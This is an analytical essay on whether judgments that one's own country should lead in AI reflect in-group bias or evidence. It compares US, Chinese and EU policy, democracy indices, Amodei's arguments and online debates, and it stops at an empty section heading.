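# In-group and nationalist bias in judgments about who should control AI

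## The claim that one's own side should lead AI, and when such a claim is biased

People often conclude that their own country, region or company should lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics suspect that many of these judgments reflect *in-group favoritism*, psychologists' term for judging or treating members of one's own group better than others because they belong to it. Defenders answer that some sides really are more trustworthy than others, and that a person may recognise this even about her own side. The dispute matters in practice because governments restrict chip sales, subsidise data centres and oppose international rules partly in the belief that their side should lead.

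A country can lead in AI by building the most capable systems, owning the chips and data centres that run them, selling the technology to others, or writing the standards and laws that others follow. The US and Chinese governments and the European Union each claim to lead in at least one of these ways.

### What three governments say

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of President Trump's senior advisers describe a race for "global dominance" that the United States and its allies must win. Their main reason is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. They want allies to build on American technology so that they don't come to depend on rivals for it. They also appeal to values, arguing that the United States should have leading open models (models anyone may download and modify) "founded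 on American values". They say it should resist much of what international bodies have proposed, in part because Chinese companies have tried to use those bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

By contrast, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published the same month by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as an "international public good", names the United Nations as the main channel for governing it, and calls for respect for national sovereignty and help for developing countries. It does not claim that China should lead. That absence is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders want, because a diplomatic text addressed to every government is an unlikely place to announce an ambition to dominate. Some of the requests also serve China's interests. The plan calls on governments to reduce and remove "technology barriers", and American export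 controls create such barriers for China.

Beijing has since gone further. In July 2026, several government departments issued a second action plan covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). That month President Xi Jinping also announced a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, calls the organization a public good. A state that founds the body where others discuss the rules is exercising a form of leadership, even if it calls it something else.

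In *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), concedes that the EU relies on outside suppliers for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. It wants Europe to develop and control critical technologies itself and to "lead the standard setting" for the most important ones. Its argument is partly about security, since a foreign supplier can use this dependence against the EU, and partly about a "European way" that puts safety, transparency, human oversight and fundamental rights first.

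By September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had narrowed Europe's ambition for AI. She told the European Parliament that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*. A year earlier the official line had been that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". She still claimed a role for Europe in setting guardrails, and announced plans to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks of their models. Talk of a race has also continued. On November 30 the EU's special envoy for industrial AI said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

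Each government claims the kind of leadership within its reach. The United States has the models and the chips and wants dominance in both. The European Union has much less of either and stresses standards and values. China stresses openness and the United Nations while American officials try to keep advanced chips from it. This pattern probably reflects some self-interest, but it is also sensible for a government to build on its country's strengths, so the pattern alone cannot show that anyone's judgment is biased.

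### Three claims that people run together

An official who argues that "we should lead" is usually making more than one claim, and the claims need different kinds of evidence.

The claim that one's own side is ahead in AI is about the present, and outsiders can check it. The White House holds that the United States currently leads in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. European Commission figures are consistent with this. They show that European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70 percent of that market. The EU also makes only about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors.

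Officials who report bad news about their own side are more credible up to a point, since pride would push them the other way. But a government has motives to overstate its lag as well as its lead, and which motive is stronger depends on what it is asking for. The Commission reports these weaknesses in a document that asks for very large investments, including an estimated additional 120 billion euros for semiconductors. Similarly, on the web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, American officials complain that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid, and then ask for faster permits.

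The claim that one's own side would behave better is a forecast about how a government or company would use a degree of power that perhaps nobody has held before. The evidence for it therefore has to be indirect, such as past conduct, courts, elections and the freedom of outsiders to object. Parts of the claim can be tested. The White House wants a government centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and anyone with access to the models could run such a test on American as well as Chinese ones. The Commission points to law, such as its requirement that large platforms assess systemic risks before they launch new features. But "better" also contains a value judgment. Someone who cares most about free speech and someone who cares most about non-interference between states could agree on every fact about the United States and China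 and still disagree about which would behave better.

The claim that *the long-run future would be better if our side led* is the most ambitious of the three, and the official statements contain the least argument for it. Even if the leader behaves well, the claim holds only if the lead lasts, the leader keeps control of the systems it builds, and the effort to get ahead does no more damage than the leader's good conduct makes up for.

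A country might use very powerful AI better than its rival would, yet the long-run outcome could still be worse if that country led. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A has an 80 percent chance of using the AI well and country B has a 50 percent chance. Suppose also that A can take the lead only by hurrying. A disaster would ruin the outcome for everyone, and hurrying raises its probability from 10 percent to 50 percent. The probability of a good outcome is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, if A leads, and 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent, if B leads without a race. If hurrying raised the probability of disaster only to 20 percent, A's lead would be preferable, at 64 percent against 45. So a person who has shown that her country would behave better still has to account for the risk of hurrying to get it into the lead.

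In practice, official statements mix the three claims. The White House says in one sentence that America leads and in the next that it must turn that lead into an "enduring global alliance", without giving a reason why the rest of the world should want this. The Commission argues that Europe should lead in standards because it depends on foreign suppliers, but independence would require only that Europe be able to refuse other people's standards. The Chinese ministry describes AI as a good for all humanity and then calls for a system built on national sovereignty, which assumes that governments speak for the people they rule. None of these gaps proves bias, but in each case unexamined loyalty could have taken the place of an argument.

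### Bias, loyalty and interest

A Chinese engineer would be showing in-group favoritism if he called a data leak at a Chinese AI company an accident and the same leak at an American company negligence, only because of who was responsible. *Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. An American analyst does this if she hopes export controls are working and therefore looks for errors only in the reports that find they are failing. When the wanted conclusion benefits oneself or one's organisation, psychologists call this *self-serving bias*. An example is the head of a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable AI models) sincerely concluding that the world will be safest if that company develops more powerful AI first.

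Patriotism and nationalism are attitudes, and a person can have either without making any particular mistake. *Patriotism* is attachment to one's country. A French researcher shows it if she turns down a well-paid job in California because she wants AI research in France to flourish. *Nationalism* adds the belief that one's country is superior or should dominate. The same researcher would be a nationalist if she thought France should set the terms of AI for everyone because the French are wiser. Patriotism can still distort judgment, because people who love their country have a reason to want good news about it.

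*Partiality* means openly giving more weight to one's own people's interests. A health minister who wants scarce computing power to go to her own country's hospitals first is partial, but she need not believe anything false about foreign hospitals. Von der Leyen came close to this in the press release *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), where she defended the package as being about "protecting our citizens, defending our interests and making our own choices". This is mainly a statement about whom she serves, so statistics could not refute it. Philosophers disagree about how far such partiality may go, which is a question of values.

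### Biased, false and insincere claims

A belief is biased when something irrelevant to its truth pushed the person towards it, but it may still be true. An American official who was sure in July 2025 that his country led in AI models may have believed it out of pride, without looking at any comparisons, and he would have been right. But if he would have been just as sure if his country had not led, other people can learn almost nothing from his confidence and have to look at the models for themselves.

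Two people can hold opposite beliefs and both be biased. An American and a Chinese official might each be certain that his own government would use advanced AI with more restraint than the other's. At most one of them is right, and both are wrong if the two governments would be equally reckless. Loyalty could have produced both beliefs. Exposing one official's bias therefore does nothing to support the other's view. In much of the public argument, though, each side treats evidence of the other's prejudice as evidence for its own position.

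Export controls are a real case in which each party's view fits its own interests. The White House treats strong controls on AI chips as a national security matter and wants to press allies into adopting them, with tariffs if necessary. The Commission, which represents countries facing such pressure, complains of "unjustified or wide-ranging export controls" without saying whose. The Chinese ministry calls for the removal of barriers. The fit between view and interest is a reason to be suspicious of all three, but one of them might still be correct, and only examining what the controls do could show which.

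Insincerity is different from bias. Suppose a European negotiator privately thinks that American and European safety rules are about equally good, but praises the European ones because they would favour European firms. Her belief is accurate and her reasoning is sound, but she is misleading her audience. The remedy would be to expose her motives, since she has no error to correct. Soares and Jahangir quote a complaint of roughly this type from Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. He finds it ironic that von der Leyen praises guardrails while the Commission works with the technology industry to deregulate. If he is right, her conduct does not match her words, but that does not show that loyalty to Europe has biased her judgment.

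Official statements are poor evidence of bias because committees write them to persuade, so they show what a government wants others to believe. Finding out whether loyalty distorts judgment requires looking at how individuals judge, preferably when they are not trying to persuade anyone.

### Four positions and where they part

Some people hold that the preference for one's own side rests on evidence, because political systems differ in ways that matter for AI and an honest observer may find that her own is safer. Others see it as patriotism presented as analysis, and expect that the same people would argue just as confidently for another country if they had grown up there. Critics of the industry say that companies and laboratories call their own lead safe because they profit from it. Defenders of partiality see little wrong with favoring one's own side, because they think a government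 owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners and may act accordingly.

These positions overlap, since someone can consistently believe that AI is safer if democracies control it and that some executives exploit this belief. The disagreement is sharpest over a few questions that research can at least partly answer. Do people judge the same act more harshly when a foreign country commits it? Do people who belong to none of the groups being compared reach the same verdict as the contenders' own citizens? Do the people who dominate the debate share so much background that their agreement is only weak evidence? Another question, about method, is how far someone who suspects she is biased should lower her confidence.

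Someone who defends openly favoring her own country can keep her view even if the answers to all of these questions are as bad as possible, as long as she claims only that her country may look after its own people. The answers start to matter once she also claims that the rest of the world would be better off if her country led AI. Governments routinely make this second claim. The European Commission speaks of Europe's "interests and values" together, and only the appeal to values gives outsiders any reason to agree.

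## The case that the preference rests on evidence

An appeal to values gives outsiders a reason to agree only if they can check it. Defenders of an American lead think outsiders can check theirs, because it rests on a difference between political systems and doesn't require Americans to be better people than anyone else. In a liberal democracy, voters, judges, journalists and legislators can obstruct or remove the people in power, whereas the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) tolerates no organization that could do this to it. Advanced AI will give governments new means of coercion. Defenders conclude that AI is safer with a government that other people can restrain, and that someone from neither country could see this just as well as an American could.

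### How the two systems compare

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on each country, typically five or more per question, to score things such as media censorship and the impartiality of officials. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and respect for civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States 0.57 and China 0.04 for 2025. The American organisation Freedom House reports a similar gap in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which gives the United States 81 points out of 100. Mainland China gets 9, according to Chinascope, a website that follows Chinese-language media.

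V-Dem also scores separate aspects of each system. The figures below, for 2025, come from the report by Nord and colleagues.

| | Liberal democracy overall | Checks on government and civil liberties | Equality among social groups | Reasoned public debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
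| China | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The gap between the United States and China is widest on checks and civil liberties, which matter most to the argument. On equality among social groups, the United States scores about as far from Taiwan as from China. The scores are evidence that the checks exist, but they can't prove that liberal democracy is best, because both organisations define good government in liberal terms.

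Some of these checks leave a public record. Nord and colleagues cite a count of more than 600 lawsuits against the Trump administration, almost 200 of them in federal appeals courts. When the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs, President Trump called the justices "fools" and imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law, which Nord and colleagues read as circumventing the court. Still, the court publicly ruled against a sitting president, and he looked for another legal basis instead of ignoring the ruling. Comparable rulings against Xi Jinping in Chinese courts are hard to name.

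Defenders point to China's repression of Uyghurs and Tibetans and its policing of ordinary speech. Critics bring up the destruction of Native American societies, and defenders answer that a forecast should rest on how each government behaves now. Defenders also cite the one-child policy, sometimes overstating its effect. China's birth rate fell most steeply in the 1970s, before the policy began, so the policy probably did not cause most of the decline. But their objection still holds, because they are alarmed that a government thought it had the authority to decide how many children people could have.

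A Chinese citizen might reply that the same government brought electricity to her village and made her an engineer. Defenders of the preference answer that China's growth started from a very low base, partly because of the party's earlier policies, and that Taiwan and South Korea grew very fast without communist rule. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the CCP's system achieved something unique, but it supports democracy less, since both of those economies took off under right-wing dictatorships. China's growth also took more than an end to terrible policies, since economic reform can fail badly, as it did in Russia in the 1990s.

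### Why AI would make autocracy worse

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American frontier AI lab Anthropic, has made the best-known argument that AI raises the stakes of this comparison. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he warned that authoritarian governments might use powerful AI to repress their citizens in ways that would be extremely hard to undo. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes how this could happen. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse to do the worst things. With AI, an autocrat would no longer need their cooperation. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and software could read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government. A chatbot that knew someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions.

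Amodei also sees a danger to other countries. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so a country that gets ahead may extend its lead until nobody can catch up. He fears that an autocracy with such a lead could establish a worldwide dictatorship. He therefore wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and to refuse to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres.

Amodei says he is most worried about those who have the most access to AI, start with the most political power or have a history of repression. He ranks the CCP first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. He denies any animus towards China and says its people would be the most likely victims. His criteria don't mention nationality, so they can apply to any country. He puts the United States ahead of China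 on access to AI, and few people would dispute that it also has more power abroad. China can therefore come first only because of its form of government and its record of repression. His reason for ranking it above the United States would weaken if those differences shrank.

One objection is that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, which need not predict how it treats foreigners. The United States was a democracy when it helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran and Guatemala. Amodei's claim about runaway leads partly answers this, because a government with overwhelming power over others could extend its methods to them. But that shows only that China could use a lead this way, and the indices of domestic freedom can't show how likely it would be to do so.

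Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, objects to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, which Amodei calls an "entente". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the plan is fundamentally flawed whatever one's geopolitical preferences, and bad for American security too. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, so the winner of the race to build it could lose control as easily as anyone else. Someone can accept everything Amodei believes about the CCP and still agree with Tegmark.

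### What Taiwan shows

Critics often suspect that distrust of China's government is really distrust of Chinese people or culture. Taiwan helps separate the two because it shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage but has a different political system. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that Taiwan scored 93 out of 100 in Freedom House's latest assessment, with 38 of 40 points for political rights and 55 of 60 for civil liberties. Its total score is 12 points above that of the United States. The newspaper adds that power has changed hands peacefully in Taiwan since 2000.

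Taiwan's scores show that Chinese culture doesn't make liberal government impossible. Taiwan was a one-party dictatorship under martial law until 1987, and its culture did not become less Chinese when that ended. Governments also differ in two other places with ethnic Chinese majorities, Singapore and Hong Kong, which fall in between on V-Dem's index at 0.36 and 0.14.

The comparison with Taiwan is imperfect because Taiwan is small, was a Japanese colony for fifty years and has long depended on American protection, any of which may have helped it become democratic. The comparison still gives defenders a good reply to the charge of prejudice, provided they accept its implications. Someone who objects only to China's regime should be as comfortable with a Taiwanese lead in AI as with an American one, and should drop the objection to China if its government became as constrained as Taiwan's.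 Defenders who would still want America to lead in that case have another reason, possibly loyalty.

### Which reasons matter in the long run

Some people who are neither American nor Chinese also support this case. One, an Australian with many American friends, first asked whether the preference was merely selfish, then set aside several of the usual arguments.

On this view, the persecution of minorities counts for little in a calculation about trillions of future people. If the CCP controlled the future, nearly everyone might be culturally Han Chinese, and few people would then belong to a persecuted group. Censorship might ease, because a government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from dissent. Central planning might work, since advanced AI could process the information that markets now handle. The Australian therefore expected the average person's life under a CCP-led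 future to go fairly well.

These concessions are generous, and some are doubtful. Minorities would be absent partly because the state had forcibly assimilated them, which most people would consider a grave wrong in itself. The Australian acknowledged that the picture looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights apart from their effects on welfare. Secure autocracies have rarely relaxed censorship, and freedom to say things that can't change anything is worth less than ordinary free speech. But the concessions are some evidence against bias, because someone looking only for arguments against China would be unlikely to give up the most familiar ones.

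The remaining argument was mainly about the capacity for moral change. People now recognise wrongs, such as slavery, that earlier societies defended, and the best possible future may depend on further such discoveries. A society that lets people argue for strange and unpopular ideas is more likely to make them than one where a few leaders decide doctrine. V-Dem's scores for reasoned public debate, 0.61 for the United States and 0.23 for China, are indirect evidence for this. The CCP can also correct its mistakes, as it did when it abandoned much of its economic dogma after 1978 and when it gave up its zero-COVID policy in 2022 after protests and economic damage. But its leaders decide which mistakes to correct, and they are unlikely to permit open argument about whether they should rule.

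The Australian also noted that utilitarianism, concern for the far future and similar views, which the Australian agreed with most, are more common in the West. This is much weaker evidence. It judges a society's moral progress by how closely its views match one's own, and a committed Marxist could use the same test to favour China. Many people in the West also believe in eternal punishment, which most utilitarians find appalling. The argument is stronger if it appeals only to a society's ability to discover its own mistakes, whatever it now believes.

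A further reason concerned the likely size of each country's lead rather than its values. Since the United States is ahead, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. An American lead could be wide enough to leave time for safety work. The same argument would favour China if China were ahead, and it assumes that the leader would use the time to slow down. The Australian was unsure about that assumption and could not say which lead would make war less likely, but still concluded that an American lead would be better.

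### The safety communities

Even a government with excellent values can't use AI well after losing control of it. Defenders therefore ask which country's developers are more likely to build systems that do what people intend. In March 2025, they could point to government institutes in the United States and Britain that test models, independent evaluators such as METR, laboratories with published safety policies, employees who had resigned in protest, and eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They saw few Chinese equivalents. They also argued that officials who have never thought about superhuman AI will make worse decisions when it arrives.

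Their list is better evidence for favoring the West than for favoring the United States, since Hinton and Bengio both made their careers largely in Canada. It also left out some Chinese work. A dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about human extinction. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. That July the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control.

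Defenders who know of this work reply that there is less of it, that it mostly follows Western ideas, and that it comes more from academics and local governments than from the heads of leading laboratories. That was probably true in 2025. But outsiders who don't read Chinese would miss much of what exists, and China's government reveals little about its deliberations. The difference may also exist partly because Western companies build the most powerful systems, which gives Western researchers more reason to worry about them. Chinese researchers might worry more if China moved ahead.

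The size of a safety community is also only a rough guide to its influence. Ten thousand safety researchers would not help if the leading company ignored them, and resignations in protest are evidence that staff were concerned but also that they failed to persuade management. It would be better to compare what developers in each country do before releasing a risky model, and whether anyone can stop a release.

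### From a better system to a better government

Even if democracies generally use power better than autocracies, the government of a particular democracy at a given time may not use AI well. Recent American experience has made this possibility hard to ignore.

V-Dem lowered the United States' score on its Liberal Democracy Index from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which put it 51st of 179 countries. The uncertainty range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores in the dataset, which goes back to 1789, followed a larger one-year fall. The score for legislative checks fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial checks fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues report that Congress is now unlikely to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive.

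Freedom House records a smaller decline of 3 points in 2025 and 12 since 2005. It blames growing executive dominance, a dysfunctional legislature, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption. The two organisations agree that there has been a decline, but they weigh factors differently, so its size is uncertain. V-Dem's figures cover the end of 2025 and use election scores from 2024, so they don't reflect the midterm elections of November 2026, which Nord and colleagues had expected to be decisive.

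As defenders can point out, the comparison still favours the United States by a wide margin, since 0.57 is much closer to Australia's score than to China's. But a smaller advantage justifies smaller risks. In the invented example earlier, country A had an 80 percent chance of using AI well if it avoided disaster, and country B had 50 percent. Hurrying to put A ahead was worthwhile as long as the risk of disaster stayed below about 44 percent. If A's chance of using AI well falls to 65 percent, that limit drops to about 31 percent. A defender who was confident in 2024 should therefore now accept less risk for the sake of an American lead, unless she expects the decline to reverse soon.

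The mechanism Amodei describes raises a harder problem, because if AI lets a ruler act without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, it does so for elected rulers too. Courts also depend on people to carry out their judgments. Today's scores measure checks that work partly because governments need many people, and powerful AI would remove some of that need. The more transformative AI turns out to be, the less useful those scores are for predicting how a democracy would behave with it.

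Amodei recognises this, which is why he places democracies second on his list. He warns that a handful of people might operate an army of drones, and says that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. But he thinks the US government could probably record public conversations on a massive scale without violating the Constitution, and he suggests new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. So part of his case for arming democracies depends on protections that did not exist when he wrote.

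A critic in the American magazine Current Affairs finds it absurd to describe these dangers and then help to arm a military under President Trump, an "unhinged imperialist billionaire" in the critic's words. The objection has some merit even without the insult, because a general preference for democracies can't settle whether to trust this president. Defenders could reply that presidents leave office, while the CCP doesn't plan to give up power. The strength of this reply depends on whether the important decisions about AI take one presidential term or several decades.

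Even a durable democracy may not last over very long periods. A political system with a 99 percent chance of surviving each decade would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 4,590 years. A defender of the preference who cares about the distant future therefore has to explain why a good government would stay good, or how AI could help it stay good without also entrenching its faults.

### How much agreement from outsiders adds

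In-group favoritism would lead Americans, but not a Brazilian or a Kenyan, to prefer an American lead whether or not it was better for the world. Agreement from a *third-party judge*, someone who belongs to none of the groups being compared, therefore helps defenders of the preference because it suggests that the conclusion does not depend on being American.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American has a 90 percent chance of favouring an American lead if it would be better, and an 80 percent chance if it would not. For an unattached outsider, the chances are 70 and 30 percent. Someone who starts out undecided should become 53 percent confident that an American lead would be better on hearing that the American favours it, and 70 percent confident on hearing that the outsider does. The outsider's opinion is more informative because it depends more on the facts.

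An Australian is somewhere in between. Australia is a military ally of the United States, so an American lead would probably make it safer. Australians also share a language and much of their news and entertainment with Americans, and live in a liberal democracy. If, because of these ties, an Australian would favour an American lead 80 percent of the time when it was better and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, the listener's confidence should rise only to 57 percent. The Australian supporter described above was open about having American friends and more experience of the United States than of China, which makes the reasoning easier to judge but doesn't remove the influence of those ties.

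Adding more Australians would not help much either. If they all rely on the same English-language reports about China, they will share any mistakes in those reports, and averaging their opinions won't remove this *correlated error*. Australians also disagree with one another. Another Australian saw the country as beholden to both powers. This person admired China's social cohesion and large engineering projects but disliked both governments, and would rather take a chance on AI that neither could control.

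Stronger evidence for the defenders would come from people whose loyalties favor the other side, such as Chinese citizens who are free to speak and still prefer an American lead, or from surveys in countries allied with neither side. The judgments of people who know both societies well would also help. One person who grew up in Hong Kong, with friends and relatives on both sides of its protests, and later settled in Britain, said the answer depends on which party governs the United States when the technology arrives, which companies influence it, and whether the AI obeys a few individuals or a set of principles that others can revise.

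## The case that the preference is patriotism presented as analysis

Many Americans who want their country to build AGI first are confident in that view. In March 2025 a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, noted that the view seemed common among the movement's Americans. The member asked whether evidence supported it or whether it was patriotism in disguise, and suggested trying to convince an imaginary, open-minded Chinese citizen of it.

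Besides citing China's economic growth, the imaginary citizen could argue that a party still officially working towards communism might share AI's wealth with people who lose their jobs. She could add that American courts have given companies broad rights, which companies managed by AI could use to influence policy. She also thought that Chinese officials had a head start in using AI to run a society.

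She won't be persuaded that America should win just because it is America, so the exercise filters out appeals to loyalty. But she isn't a neutral judge, and a good argument might not persuade her. Her own arguments also need checking. Chinese companies can own property and sign contracts much as American ones can, and a head start in governing with AI may be exactly what the party's critics fear.

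### An assumption in need of a defence

A month later Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, asked a similar question in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025). ("USG" is the US government.) Tomás B. complained that prominent Americans in AI seemed to take it as an axiom that an American AGI would be better, and asked whether anyone had written a justification and what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system.

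The replies gave many reasons, including the checks on government described in the previous section. But one participant thought that people who rely on such a consequential assumption should already have stated and defended it, and should say whom a Chinese AGI would be worse for. The participant also doubted that the phrase "Western values" meant much, and cited a 2011 study in which Christian Welzel used World Values Survey data from 87 countries. He found more support for values such as personal autonomy and free expression in Japan than in the United States. The difference between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for education, access to information and scientific output. His result weakens arguments based on culture, but not those based on institutions such as checks on government.

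It is harder to say whom it would be worse for. Another participant observed that most people who argue for America are Americans or could become Americans, and so expect to have a say in a future that America leads. Foreigners would have no vote. A Russian emigrant noticed the same problem in Anthropic's refusal to support mass *domestic* surveillance, which doesn't cover people abroad. When the emigrant objected, several Americans, including employees of AI laboratories, replied that a foreigner should be more relaxed about American surveillance. They may have had good reasons, but the emigrant understandably concluded that they cared less about foreigners' rights.

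A belief may be right even if the people who hold it can't defend it. Most people couldn't explain how scientists established that smoking causes cancer, but they can rely on the researchers who did the work. In early 2025 it was unclear whether anyone had done the equivalent work on AI. The sceptics had therefore found that an argument was missing, which is a good reason to hold the belief less confidently, though not to reject it.

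### Reasons that change while the conclusion stays

If people settled on the conclusion first, their reasons should be easy to replace. A participant in the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* (2025) reports that the same person would tell some listeners that the main worry was a higher chance of losing control of AI, and tell others that it was the Chinese Communist Party's values. ("X risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) The participant suspected that most people had some other reason and chose whichever justification would appeal to the listener. Another participant suggested that American safety advocates might be partly following "dumb instincts" about their own nation being good.

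Others in the discussion said that this didn't match their experience. One attributed perhaps 40% of the harm from a Chinese win to a greater risk of AI takeover, and 60% to a worse future if AI did not take over. Another cared more about the time a large American lead would give for safety work than about the party's values, but wouldn't be surprised to reverse that order within six months. A person with several real reasons will mention different ones to different people, so switching between reasons doesn't prove much by itself.

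A more revealing test would be whether people become less confident when one of their reasons fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman starts out undecided. She thinks the danger of losing control triples the odds that an American lead is better, and that the Chinese Communist Party's values triple them again. She should then be 90 percent confident. If someone persuades her that Chinese laboratories are just as careful, her confidence should fall to 75 percent. If she stays at 90 percent and produces a new reason, the first one probably wasn't supporting her belief.

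A sceptic might suspect something similar of *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025). OscarD, an Australian, gave up several familiar arguments against the party but still preferred an American lead, and ends by reaffirming "the traditional conclusion" and recommending probably nothing new. Perhaps no argument would have changed that conclusion. But OscarD also thought that the surviving argument, about a free society's capacity for moral change, mattered far more than the others, in which case losing them should have made little difference. OscarD doesn't report a level of confidence before and after giving up those arguments, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

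Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that he was torn and might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite his family's history with the party, though he thought both possibilities incredibly risky. His answer shows that an informed person can weigh the same considerations and lean the other way, and his family history makes loyalty to the party an unlikely explanation.

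### Three different threats

Arjun Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome* (2026), argues that Americans who call for victory in the AI race slide between different fears:

- **Conquest.** China overthrows or controls the US government, perhaps while taking over the whole world.
- **Defeat in a cold war.** China becomes richer and more admired, and other countries copy its system as many have copied America's.
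- **A secure Chinese regime.** The party uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, whereas an American victory would have let the United States replace it.

Panickssery collects statements from six prominent people. He thinks Amodei's warning about AI-enabled repression points to a secure regime. He says most of the other statements suggest conquest, which is the fear he considers unfounded. The danger is that a speaker accurately describes what the party could do to people in China, and an American audience concludes that the party is about to do the same to them.

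The complaint is fair to some of the six. Senator Ted Cruz goes directly from a Chinese victory to "global surveillance and control" without explaining how the party's power would spread. The complaint is less fair to Amodei, who explains that step with his argument about runaway leads.

Each fear needs its own evidence. A person who worries about conquest should study how China treats other countries. A liberal would find it awkward to object to defeat in a cold war if other countries copy China freely, although a dictator who buys Chinese surveillance software is choosing for people who had no say. A secure regime would be terrible for Chinese people who want political change, but it directly threatens Americans only if they were planning to overthrow the party, a position Panickssery calls "bellicose".

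It is also unclear what winning the race would achieve. In *Winning arms races*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, challenges supporters of a race to describe their long-term plan. He supposes that America gets to AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible, have a better idea how to build it, and hurry to build their own before it was too late. To make its lead permanent, America would have to stop them through agreements or by force. If it chose force, its plan to prevent Chinese domination would start to look like a plan for American domination.

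Panickssery's list leaves out at least one serious worry. One of his critics fears that the Chinese government would gain a larger share of the resources in space and permanently impose something like its current ideology there. This could happen without an attack on the United States. One reply was that resenting a rival's peaceful growth is illiberal, though liberals could reasonably make an exception if the rival's people could never change their government.

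### Peaceful or only weak

Panickssery's evidence that China is not aggressive is mostly about its military. China has one overseas base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases and a large network of allies. China spends 1.7 percent of its national income on its armed forces, compared with 3.4 percent for the United States, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. He also quotes Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who thought that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere and that China "does not proselytize".

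Panickssery overstates how peaceful China has been. He writes that, as far as he can tell, China has never attacked a country it did not border. Readers pointed to the fifteenth-century admiral Zheng He, who fought a kingdom in Sri Lanka, and to the seventeenth-century invasion of Taiwan, then partly a Dutch colony. He also says that China has never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, but Mao's government armed communist rebels in Burma.

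Leaving out neighbours also excuses China's fighting since 1949 in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. A country could conquer most of Asia by attacking only its neighbours, because each conquest would give it new ones. Panickssery treats the repression of Tibetans as an internal matter, but it is internal only because China took control of Tibet in the 1950s.

Taiwan is the most important case. The Chinese government considers it part of China and the civil war unfinished, so an invasion would be weak evidence that China wanted to conquer Australia or the United States. Taiwan's 23 million people would still experience the invasion as a conquest. It would also affect countries far from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

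China's restraint may also reflect weakness. Until recently its navy could do little far from home, and a patient government with large ambitions would have avoided unwinnable wars just as a peaceful one would. Panickssery acknowledges this in an addendum. A European in 1895 might have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, but three years later it took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain.

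One of his readers goes further and says that China would "obviously" take over the world if it alone had superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and could do so easily, with almost no losses. The reader may be right, but nothing in the reasoning is specific to China, so it applies equally to the United States. The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. That is some evidence of American restraint, but it would be stronger if conquest had been easy. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army was enormous.

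### Who would be readier to slow down

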